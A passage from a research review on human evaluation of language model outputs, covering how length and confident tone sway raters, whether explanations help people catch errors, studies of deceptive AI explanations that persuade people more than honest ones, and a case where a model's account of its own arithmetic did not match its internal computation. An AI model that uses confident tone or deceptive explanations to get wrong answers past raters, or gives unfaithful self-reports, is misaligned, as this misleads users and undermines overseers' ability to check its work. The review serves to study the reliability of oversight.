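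| Hackenburg and colleagues | Varied with the models' instructions | Researchers checked claims afterwards | Changed their opinions |

Only the experiment in the first row varies length and accuracy independently, so it allows a rough estimate of how raters weigh one against the other. Among crowdworkers, cutting a correct answer from 100 words to 50 lowered its rating by 121 Elo points, while filling a 100-word answer with major errors lowered it by 66. Among experts, the same two changes lowered ratings by 133 and 270 points. The crowdworkers therefore penalized short answers more than major errors, while the experts penalized errors more, though the expert data are much thinner.

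These rates apply to very short answers. Someone who wants the second half of a 100-word answer may not want the second half of a 1,000-word one, and many readers would prefer the longer answer without it. The experiment also varied length, not narrative detail. The extra words in a 100-word answer can be names and dates or general advice, and the ratings don't show which of these the crowd raters were rewarding.

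It may also be wrong to say that the crowdworkers preferred detail to accuracy, because they may not have noticed the errors. A rater shows that preference only by noticing, for example, that an answer recommends ten cups of coffee a day and picking it anyway because it is fuller. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, sometimes detected the major errors in a long answer and still rated it above a short correct one. Researchers could test whether human raters do the same by repeating the experiment with the false statements underlined. The crowd's preference for the long answers would disappear if the raters had been missing the errors, and persist if they had been willing to overlook them.

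## Does a confident tone change how raters judge the facts?

Raters may miss a factual error partly because the answer sounds confident. Assertiveness is how confident an answer sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be correct. Hosking and colleagues suspected that assertiveness influences raters, and their 2023 experiments are still among the most direct tests of this.

### What an overall score leaves out

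Hosking and colleagues' comparison of overall scores with error marks covered 900 texts: summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides, some by people and the rest by four language models. The researchers predicted each text's score from the marks that a different group of crowdworkers had made for ten types of error:

predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Each e is 1 if raters marked that error and 0 if they didn't, and w is the number of points the error takes off. The researchers used lasso regression, which penalises large weights, so an error that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of zero. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Inconsistency with the prompt (such as a summary that changes a figure in the article) had a much smaller weight than refusals, as did factual errors. The other four errors each appeared in less than 1% of texts, so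 their zero weights don't show that raters would tolerate, say, harmful advice.

The small weight for factual errors could mean that the scorers didn't care about them or didn't notice them. It could also be small because raters marked the errors inaccurately. Suppose a factual error lowers a score by one point and 20% of texts contain one, but raters mark only 4% of texts as containing an error and are wrong about half of those. Then 50% of the marked texts and about 19% of the unmarked ones contain an error, so the marked texts score only 0.31 points lower on average. The regression would understate the effect by about two thirds.

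The people who marked errors also gave an overall score at the end. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for errors primes people to factor them into the overall score. That is plausible, but a rater's general impression could also have influenced both the error marks and the score.

### An answer to a different question

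An attention check produced direct evidence of a halo effect. In some pairs, one answer was the same model's reply to a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower over 97% of the time. They rightly marked it down for relevance and inconsistency with the prompt, but not for repetition, refusal or formatting.

Raters also marked the irrelevant output as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. An accurate description of a kettle is still accurate when the prompt asked about a tent. Raters made these judgments even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, and not to mark correct but irrelevant information as a factual error or a contradiction.

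Some raters may have read the sentence about the kettle's capacity as a claim about the tent, which would make it false. Such a misreading is less likely to explain the marks for self-contradiction, so they are better evidence of a halo effect. However, the test used an answer on the wrong subject, which makes a terrible impression, so it doesn't show that a good impression hides errors.

### The same models in different tones

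Hosking and colleagues varied the impression less drastically by giving five models different instructions. They told the models to be either cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic, or authoritative and persuasive, as if they knew it very well. In two other instructions, they asked for simple words suitable for a child or for complex technical language. Crowdworkers then marked errors in 1,500 answers without seeing the instructions.

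A model that tries to sound authoritative may also make more mistakes. The researchers therefore marked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The percentages of answers with a factual error were:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by the crowd | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
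| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In the first three rows, the crowd's order is the reverse of the researchers'. The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though the crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Marks for inconsistency with the prompt followed a similar pattern. The crowd marked 2.6% of assertive answers as inconsistent, and the researchers marked 19.3%.

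Tone seems to have changed how readily crowd raters called something false. With no tone instruction, they marked errors at about 21% of the researchers' rate. If that ratio had held for both tones, they would have marked errors in 5.2% of the assertive answers and 2.6% of the cautious ones, but they marked 2.2% and 7.1%. Some marks on the cautious answers may have been false alarms from raters who took the model's uncertainty as a sign that it was wrong.

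The researchers' figures rest on few answers. Their percentages are consistent with 14 wrong answers out of 57 assertive ones, 12 out of 59 with no tone instruction and 6 out of 48 cautious ones. The contrast between the assertive answers and those with no tone instruction is therefore weak. The contrast between the assertive and cautious answers is stronger. The crowd's error rate was about 22 percentage points lower than the researchers' for assertive answers and about 5 points lower for cautious ones. A rough calculation gives that 17-point difference a standard error of about 8 points, so it probably isn't due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

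The researchers' marking may also have been biased, because they knew their own hypothesis and an answer's tone can't be hidden from the person marking it. If they read the assertive answers more suspiciously, they would have found more errors there. They also left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction. The cautious answers that remained may have been about easier topics, though Hosking and colleagues report that including refusals doesn't significantly change their conclusions.

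Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the instructions changed more than tone. Errors in assertive answers may have been harder to find as well as more convincingly phrased, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Complex language didn't have the same effect on judgements of fact. The crowd marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found somewhat fewer. But the crowd overlooked repetition in complex answers, marking it in 3.2% of them, while the researchers marked it in 15.2%. Raters can spot repetition without looking anything up, so the effort of checking facts can't be the only reason they miss errors.

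The models in this experiment, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, date from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Crowdworkers' response to tone is less likely to have changed, but it needs testing on the rarer and subtler mistakes that newer models make.

### Why assertive answers score well

A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may strike people as more assertive, rather than raters rewarding confidence.

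Raters had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a clear, complete answer is more persuasive than a muddled one, so an answer's quality quite likely affected its assertiveness rating. Different people rated assertiveness and quality, so one person's mood can't explain the correlation between the two, but an impression that all readers share could.

A model that sounds unsure may also be less useful. When the researchers asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model given the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin. That reply deserves a low score for not answering the question, whatever its tone.

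Because the researchers set the tone themselves, the average scores are better evidence than the correlation. Cautious answers got the worst scores, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than answers with no tone instruction. But the sloe gin example shows that these averages also reflect changes in content.

It's also hard to change one aspect of tone alone. Raters found simple answers less assertive as well as less complex. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 193 people tried to identify the intended personalities of eight chatbots. They recognised optimism and pessimism well, but sometimes misjudged whether a chatbot was meant to sound authoritative or submissive. The paper suggests that an optimistic tone can convey confidence and make submissive wording less noticeable.

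### A penalty for doubt

Raters may dislike doubt more than they like confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets of preferred and rejected answers for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain". Both were more common in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones (5.02% against 4.47% for hedges, 2.95% against 2.72% for emphatic phrases), although the researchers had expected the preferred answers to contain more emphatic phrases. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. They preferred plain text to emphatic.

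These differences are small and come from existing data, and the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. A hedge can also indicate that an answer is less likely to be right. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. A rater who can't check an answer therefore has some reason to prefer the one that doesn't hedge, although the emphatic answers were still wrong almost half the time.

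Most people read a plainly worded answer as confident, even if it doesn't claim certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an assistant's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants could rely on the answer or choose to look it up. They relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones about as often, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

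People can learn how well a speaker's tone indicates accuracy if they get feedback, which raters usually don't. In a further test, participants found out after each of 50 questions whether they had been right to rely on the assistant. When its tone matched its accuracy, they learned within about 20 questions to rely on almost all emphatic answers and almost no hedged ones. Another group got five emphatic wrong answers among the first 20 questions and relied on wrong emphatic answers 73% of the time. Even after the tone matched the accuracy again, this group made the right choice only 86% of the time.

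### When the claims stay the same

The clearest test of tone keeps an answer's claims fixed and changes only the signs of confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues ran this test in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

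Most versions also carried a sign of high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence sign 3.77 and those with a low-confidence sign 3.62. The ratings for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so confidence made as much difference as correctness. Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between confidence and correctness, which suggests that people would rate a confident wrong answer about the same as a hesitant right one.

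Both effects are small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. The score of 3.62 for wrong answers may be more worrying, since it is well above the middle of the scale. But participants judged a single screenshot and didn't have to act on it, so they had little reason to check.

Only one of the four kinds of confidence sign was a change in wording, such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions. The others were a label, a speech bubble and a percentage. Accuracy ratings didn't differ significantly between the four. The signs were unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, but participants didn't know that, so it was reasonable for them to trust an answer less after reading that few sources supported it.

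A stronger tone doesn't always persuade people more. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. The researchers used a language model to rewrite each response with hedges, with phrases such as "undoubtedly", or with neither, without changing its content. They also varied how many facts, statistics and citations it gave. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position but were less likely to make them switch sides.

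Zhou and colleagues also found a preference for plain text over emphatic text. Perhaps "undoubtedly" makes readers wonder why the writer needed to say it. However, the AI was always right about the factual claims, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. The experiment therefore can't show whether tone makes people believe errors.

People can become much more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' average confidence on a set of questions rose from 21% to 76% after they talked with an assistant, but only 47% of their answers were correct. The researchers had picked questions on which people felt unsure, so confidence might have risen a little on a second attempt anyway. They didn't vary tone, and the assistant's arguments may have mattered more than how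 confident it sounded.

There is less evidence on friendliness. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of warmth in chatbots, found that when the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the correct answer. A friendly tone could therefore do harm if it builds trust, but the link between trust and accuracy doesn't establish that it does. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that a model's competence affected how warm people thought it was. Moving a model from minimal to medium competence raised its warmth ratings by 1.1 points, compared with 1.75 points for making the model warmer. That looks like a halo effect, though people may reasonably find a useful answer more considerate.

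### Claims that a model matches a doctor

Elangovan and colleagues warn that when experimenters use scales of perceived quality to judge facts, they can wrongly conclude from a score for medical accuracy that a model is as good as a doctor. Of the 19 papers they sampled, nine used the scales to judge facts, four used them appropriately, for example to measure users' satisfaction, and six were unclear.

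These figures don't show how common the practice is in medical research, because Elangovan and colleagues found the papers by searching for "Likert", a common type of rating scale. The nine also include a study of school essays, a usability questionnaire about a simulated patient and a survey based on a model of service quality. The other six asked people more directly to score the correctness of medical reasoning, advice or documents.

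One of the six studies had four radiologists rate summaries of chest X-rays for coherence, factual consistency, comprehensiveness and medical harmfulness, then used the ratings to produce an overall score. If that score is an average, a coherent summary with a wrong finding can score the same as a clumsy one with no wrong findings. A confident tone can also raise the factual consistency rating itself. Hiding who wrote each summary doesn't prevent this, because raters still read the prose.

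Suppose a model and a group of doctors both average 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy, but the model's more confident style adds 0.3 to its score. Without that advantage, the model would score 3.9. Even an unbiased average can hide a difference in risk, because one dangerous dose among many sound recommendations may barely lower it. To show that the model matches doctors, evaluators need to count the errors each makes and assess how serious they are.

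Radiologists and other specialists may be less swayed by a confident tone than crowdworkers because they know more about the subject. For example, a doctor who prescribes labetalol would probably notice a starting dose five times too high. Participants in the experiments on tone described here were mostly crowdworkers and ordinary users, so the results can't show how large the effect would be among doctors.

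## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Unlike a confident tone, an explanation gives a rater something to check. A rater who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug may still notice a multiplication error in the model's calculation. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, so it helps raters only if it increases their confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones.

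### Confidence and discrimination

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers to either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now out of date.

The researchers looked separately at how confident people were and how well they discriminated, meaning how well their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure of discrimination was the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one:

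AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher estimate / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Suppose someone rates two right answers as 90% and 70% likely to be correct, and two wrong answers as 80% and 60%. The right answer has the higher estimate in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75. If longer explanations add ten points to every estimate, average confidence rises from 75% to 85%, but the AUC stays at 0.75. Since only half of the answers are right, the person's overconfidence grows from 25 points to 35, and they are no better at spotting mistakes.

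With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than the 0.5 that guessing would give. A language model also internally assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users don't normally see. These probabilities did much better, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. They therefore helped identify doubtful answers, but the explanations gave people little of that information.

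People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for everyone else, and both groups' estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the questions right. On easier questions people would be less overconfident, simply because the models would be right more often.

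In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw answers that began with a statement such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident after a short explanation than after the statement alone, and more confident still after a long one. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the statement alone.

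That difference doesn't show that long explanations made people worse judges. The results were about four times as likely if length had no effect on discrimination as if it did (Bayes factor 0.23), which is moderate evidence that the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both figures are lower than those for ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the statements of certainty regardless of whether the answer was right, and people took them seriously.

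A developer could instead match the wording to the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with a rule that chose "not sure" below one cut-off, "sure" above another, and "somewhat sure" in between. They kept only the judgements for which the participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and their AUC was closer to that of the models' probabilities.

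People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, though. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right. Raters often don't need to know that, because marking an answer as doubtful is already useful. But the improvement came from how certain the model sounded, so it doesn't show that people can judge the model's reasoning.

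### Following the model when it is right and when it is wrong

People may say they are confident in an answer and still not act on it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured decisions in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The 320 participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone also saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation for the prediction, and the other three saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive one. Participants learned whether they had been right after each of 20 decisions.

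The results didn't support the researchers' preregistered prediction that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the four groups. Only neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than a prediction alone did. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect that fell short of significance, and extremely persuasive ones didn't raise reliance any further. Their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off, as the word "undoubtedly" may do. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

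It may seem odd that people can follow a fairly good adviser more often without becoming more accurate. In a choice between two options,

accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

Suppose 70% of predictions are right. If explanations make people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, the accuracy of their decisions rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. If explanations make people follow only the wrong predictions more often, by the same amount, accuracy falls by 1.5 points. With 80 people per group making 20 decisions each, the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the study could easily have missed either change.

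Marusich and colleagues found signs that W had risen at least as much as R. People who saw only a prediction were fairly good at ignoring the wrong ones, and those who also read an explanation seemed less so. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result. The task also gave readers little chance to catch a mistake, because a student could study ten hours a week and never have failed a class, as the explanation stated, and still fail.

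An explanation might raise confidence even when it has nothing to do with the case. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but their judges were language models, so the results are only a hint about people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was. With no explanation, their accuracy was 45% and their average confidence was 3.81 on a five-point scale. These figures were 48% and 3.95 with the proper explanation, and 46% and 3.90 with an explanation of a different week's forecast.

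Mismatched explanations raised confidence about as much as matching ones, similar to the effect of the empty reason in the photocopier experiment, but their advantage over no explanation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In another test, the researchers fed the forecasting program misleading data. The judges recognised its forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without an explanation and 15% of the time with one. Human raters could take the same tests, and the test with mismatched explanations would show how much of an explanation's effect depends on its content.

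### Convincing and wrong

Fact-checking is a better test of whether explanations mislead people, because researchers know which explanations support the wrong verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others, for example that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

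Crowdworkers who saw only the claims got 59% right on average. With an explanation from ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), they got 74% right and took about a minute per claim. With ten relevant passages from Wikipedia, they did about as well (73%) but took two and a half minutes.

The averages don't show how people did on the 22% of claims that ChatGPT got wrong. On those claims, people who read its explanation got 35% right, compared with 49% for people who saw no evidence. The table shows how often people's answers matched ChatGPT's verdict, including the answers of people who saw only claims or passages and never saw the verdict.

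| What people saw | Matched a right verdict | Matched a wrong verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

The explanations raised agreement with right verdicts by 26 points and with wrong ones by 14, so they helped people somewhat to tell the two apart. But people who saw the explanations still agreed with 65% of the wrong verdicts. For a yes-or-no judgement, the AUC is (1 + R − W) / 2, where R and W are the rates of agreement with right and wrong verdicts. Here it is 0.61, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for ordinary explanations, despite using different questions and models.

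The passages did better, with an AUC of about 0.67. But each group had only 16 people, and the differences in the last column have standard errors of 5 to 8 points by a rough calculation. The passages' lead over the explanations could therefore be due to chance.

Whether explanations or passages help more also depends on how often the model is right. On these figures, explanations lead to more correct answers than passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If a newer model were right on 95% of such claims, people would get about 84% right with its explanations and 78% with passages. A casual reader would be better off with the explanations. But a rater's job is to find the 5% of verdicts that are wrong, and people would still accept about two thirds of those, or more if the model's good record led them to trust it.

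When people saw explanations for both sides, they were less likely to accept a wrong verdict but also less likely to accept a right one. They had to decide which explanation to believe, and often couldn't. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim and gave his correct rank, fifth, when arguing against it, so a reader who knows nothing about baseball can't tell which number is wrong.

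Unlike that ChatGPT study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) deliberately included misleading explanations. In the experiment, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements as true or false on a five-point scale, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. For some people, the verdict came with an explanation by GPT-3, an early model. About half of the explanations were deceptive. These increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did, and were more persuasive than the honest explanations.

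One false headline was that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation hadn't mentioned any such event, while the deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. A false story may have an advantage over its correction because it is hard to give many details about something that didn't happen. But the two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly in word count, so length can't account for the result.

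The comparison with honest explanations has other weaknesses. Someone who already believes a true statement can become only slightly more convinced of it, but can become much less convinced. At least one published example also looks mislabelled. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who believed that explanation was right. The first weakness matters less when deceptive explanations are compared with wrong verdicts given without explanations, because both push people away from what the researchers took to be the truth.

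People found deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons given didn't support the verdict. For example, a television channel's support for a politician doesn't show that the channel is planning to expand, and a reader can notice this without knowing anything about the channel. Scoring high on a test of reflective thinking didn't necessarily protect people from deceptive explanations.

### Reading the reasoning step by step

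Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It may not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but a rater can still look for mistakes in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. Fifty people from university classes then looked for errors in a mixture of flawed and correct solutions, laid out in six formats:

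| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct solutions | Favourite format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller questions solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then the solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

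Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but are better at checking plain step-by-step text. The evidence for the preference is thin, since the figures of 26% and 22% represent only 13 and 11 of 50 people. The false alarm rates are also based on very few cases, as 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24.

The gap in locating errors is large enough to take more seriously. The figures are consistent with 21 out of 22 for plain steps and 12 out of 21 for the plan format. Perhaps a plan leads readers to check that the solution follows it and pay less attention to whether each step is correct. Structure doesn't always make errors harder to find, though, because people also found most of them when the model had split the problem into smaller questions. The formats also didn't all contain the same errors. In the general knowledge problems, the researchers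 planted errors only in the smaller-question and template formats.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one case each, in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable and explained why. People flagged an error in 69.0% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of explanations with no planted error.

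Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing on the page marks them. Some readers may also have filled in a step they thought too obvious to mention, which isn't clearly a failure. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for the same kinds of error in ordinary explanations from six models, it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of them. Two people checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 92%. If the labels are about right, readers are most likely to miss the most common kind of error.

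On a seven-point scale, people who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who read a flawless explanation. Those who flagged the error rated it at 1.99. Noticing an error probably lowers trust, but distrust may also make people more likely to notice errors. On a moral question, someone who dislikes the verdict has a reason to read the argument more critically.

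A confident tone made people less likely to flag errors. They flagged 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These figures average 46%, but people flagged about 58% of the explanations with planted errors, so the figures seem to include the flawless explanations too. Some of the decline may therefore come from fewer false alarms. A confident tone could make people less willing to object to anything without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

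### When people do find the mistakes

There is also good evidence that explanations can help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people looked for errors in solutions to mathematical problems. They detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary step-by-step text and 80.6% to 85.6% with three interactive displays. The best display, an interactive graph, was also the fastest to use, at 58 seconds compared with 65 for ordinary text. Participants preferred it too, so the format people like most can also be a good one for checking.

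The same formula, AUC = (1 + R − W) / 2, allows a rough comparison between studies that asked for yes-or-no judgements and the one that asked for probabilities. Where errors were planted, R is the share of flawless explanations that people did not flag, and W is the share of flawed explanations in which they missed the error.

| Study | What people had to detect | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Wrong answers with ordinary explanations | 0.59–0.60 |
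| Si and colleagues | Wrong verdicts on factual claims | 0.61 |
| Park and colleagues | Missing steps in a moral argument | 0.62 |
| Park and colleagues | Invented details | 0.75 |
| Park and colleagues | Contradictions | 0.77 |
| Lim and colleagues | One planted error in plain step-by-step text | 0.94 |

People did best when spotting the mistake took no outside knowledge, as with a wrong sum, a contradiction or a mention of an object that isn't in the picture. They did worst when they needed to know something that wasn't on the page. Steyvers and colleagues told people judging trivia answers not to look anything up, so careful reading couldn't help them much. The two groups of studies also asked different questions. Lim and Park and their colleagues asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which probably made them read more critically than people who only had to estimate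 whether an answer was right.

Even in the fact-checking experiment, people could often recognise a wrong explanation by a visible inconsistency. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge and politician, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When people overruled a wrong explanation, they pointed to such a contradiction about 41% of the time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that people use inconsistencies to recognise unreliable answers.

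Sources can help with mistakes that aren't visible in the answer. The same work found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones, though it adds that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help. In a less encouraging study by Si and colleagues, crowdworkers who had both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation were right on 43% of the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, compared with 54% for those who had only the passages. The groups were small, but the explanation may have influenced how people read the evidence.

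Raters' high scores for finding planted errors probably overstate how well they would find real ones. If a researcher changes one number in a correct solution, the later steps may no longer fit it, and a careful reader can spot the mismatch. A model that makes a mistake early on usually continues from the wrong number, so the later steps agree with it and the rater has to find the original mistake without that clue.

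## How well can people judge what a model says about itself?

Self-reports (a model's statements about its own reasoning, knowledge, states or behaviour) are harder to rate than answers because they are harder to check. A rater can catch a wrong step in a solution because everything needed to check it is on the page. With a statement such as "I compared the three options and ruled out the first", the comparison, if there was one, took place inside the model, and the rater usually has no other record of it.

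A self-report is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Raters can judge plausibility from the text alone, but they need other evidence to judge faithfulness. What could serve as evidence depends on what the report is about:

| What the model reports | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "I added the ones and carried the 1" | Tracing the internal computation, or changing the prompt to see what affects the answer |
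| Knowledge and behaviour | "I would probably get this right" | Running the model many times and counting |
| Feelings or experience | "I find this conversation upsetting" | No agreed test; at most, researchers can check whether the report depends on some internal state |

### The reasons people give

People also give convincing accounts of processes they can't observe. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explaining their own behaviour often name a plausible cause instead of recalling the real one. In one of their studies, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

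In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a cause. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. These statements may well have been true, but they would have been just as true without the word pairs, so they can't explain the increase.

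Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and the person typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Most didn't mention the hint afterwards. One participant said, "It just dawned on me." Another, a psychology professor, described thinking about swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. He may really have pictured the monkeys, but both accounts leave out the swinging cord, and the detail in his makes the omission harder to suspect.

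People who only read a description of such experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common beliefs about what causes what. If so, a rater who judges a reported cause by its plausibility is using the same beliefs that produced the report, and will tend to accept it whether or not it is right. Judging this way works when the real cause is obvious but fails when it is strange, like the position of stockings on a table.

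*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. It also argues that agreement between participants and observers doesn't show that the participants were guessing, because an observer may guess a cause that a participant did notice. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people could never report such causes accurately.

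Ericsson and Simon, by contrast, argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data when combined with other data (quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*). People who rate a model's self-reports usually have no other data to combine them with.

### How the model added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had some of that other data. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now outdated. When the model added 36 and 59, one path produced a total near 92. Another computed the last digit of the sum, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

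The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation.

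A rater who checks this explanation line by line will find nothing wrong. Every sum is correct, and the steps lead in order to the right answer. Careful reading helped people find planted errors in a model's solutions, but it can't help here because the error isn't in the arithmetic.

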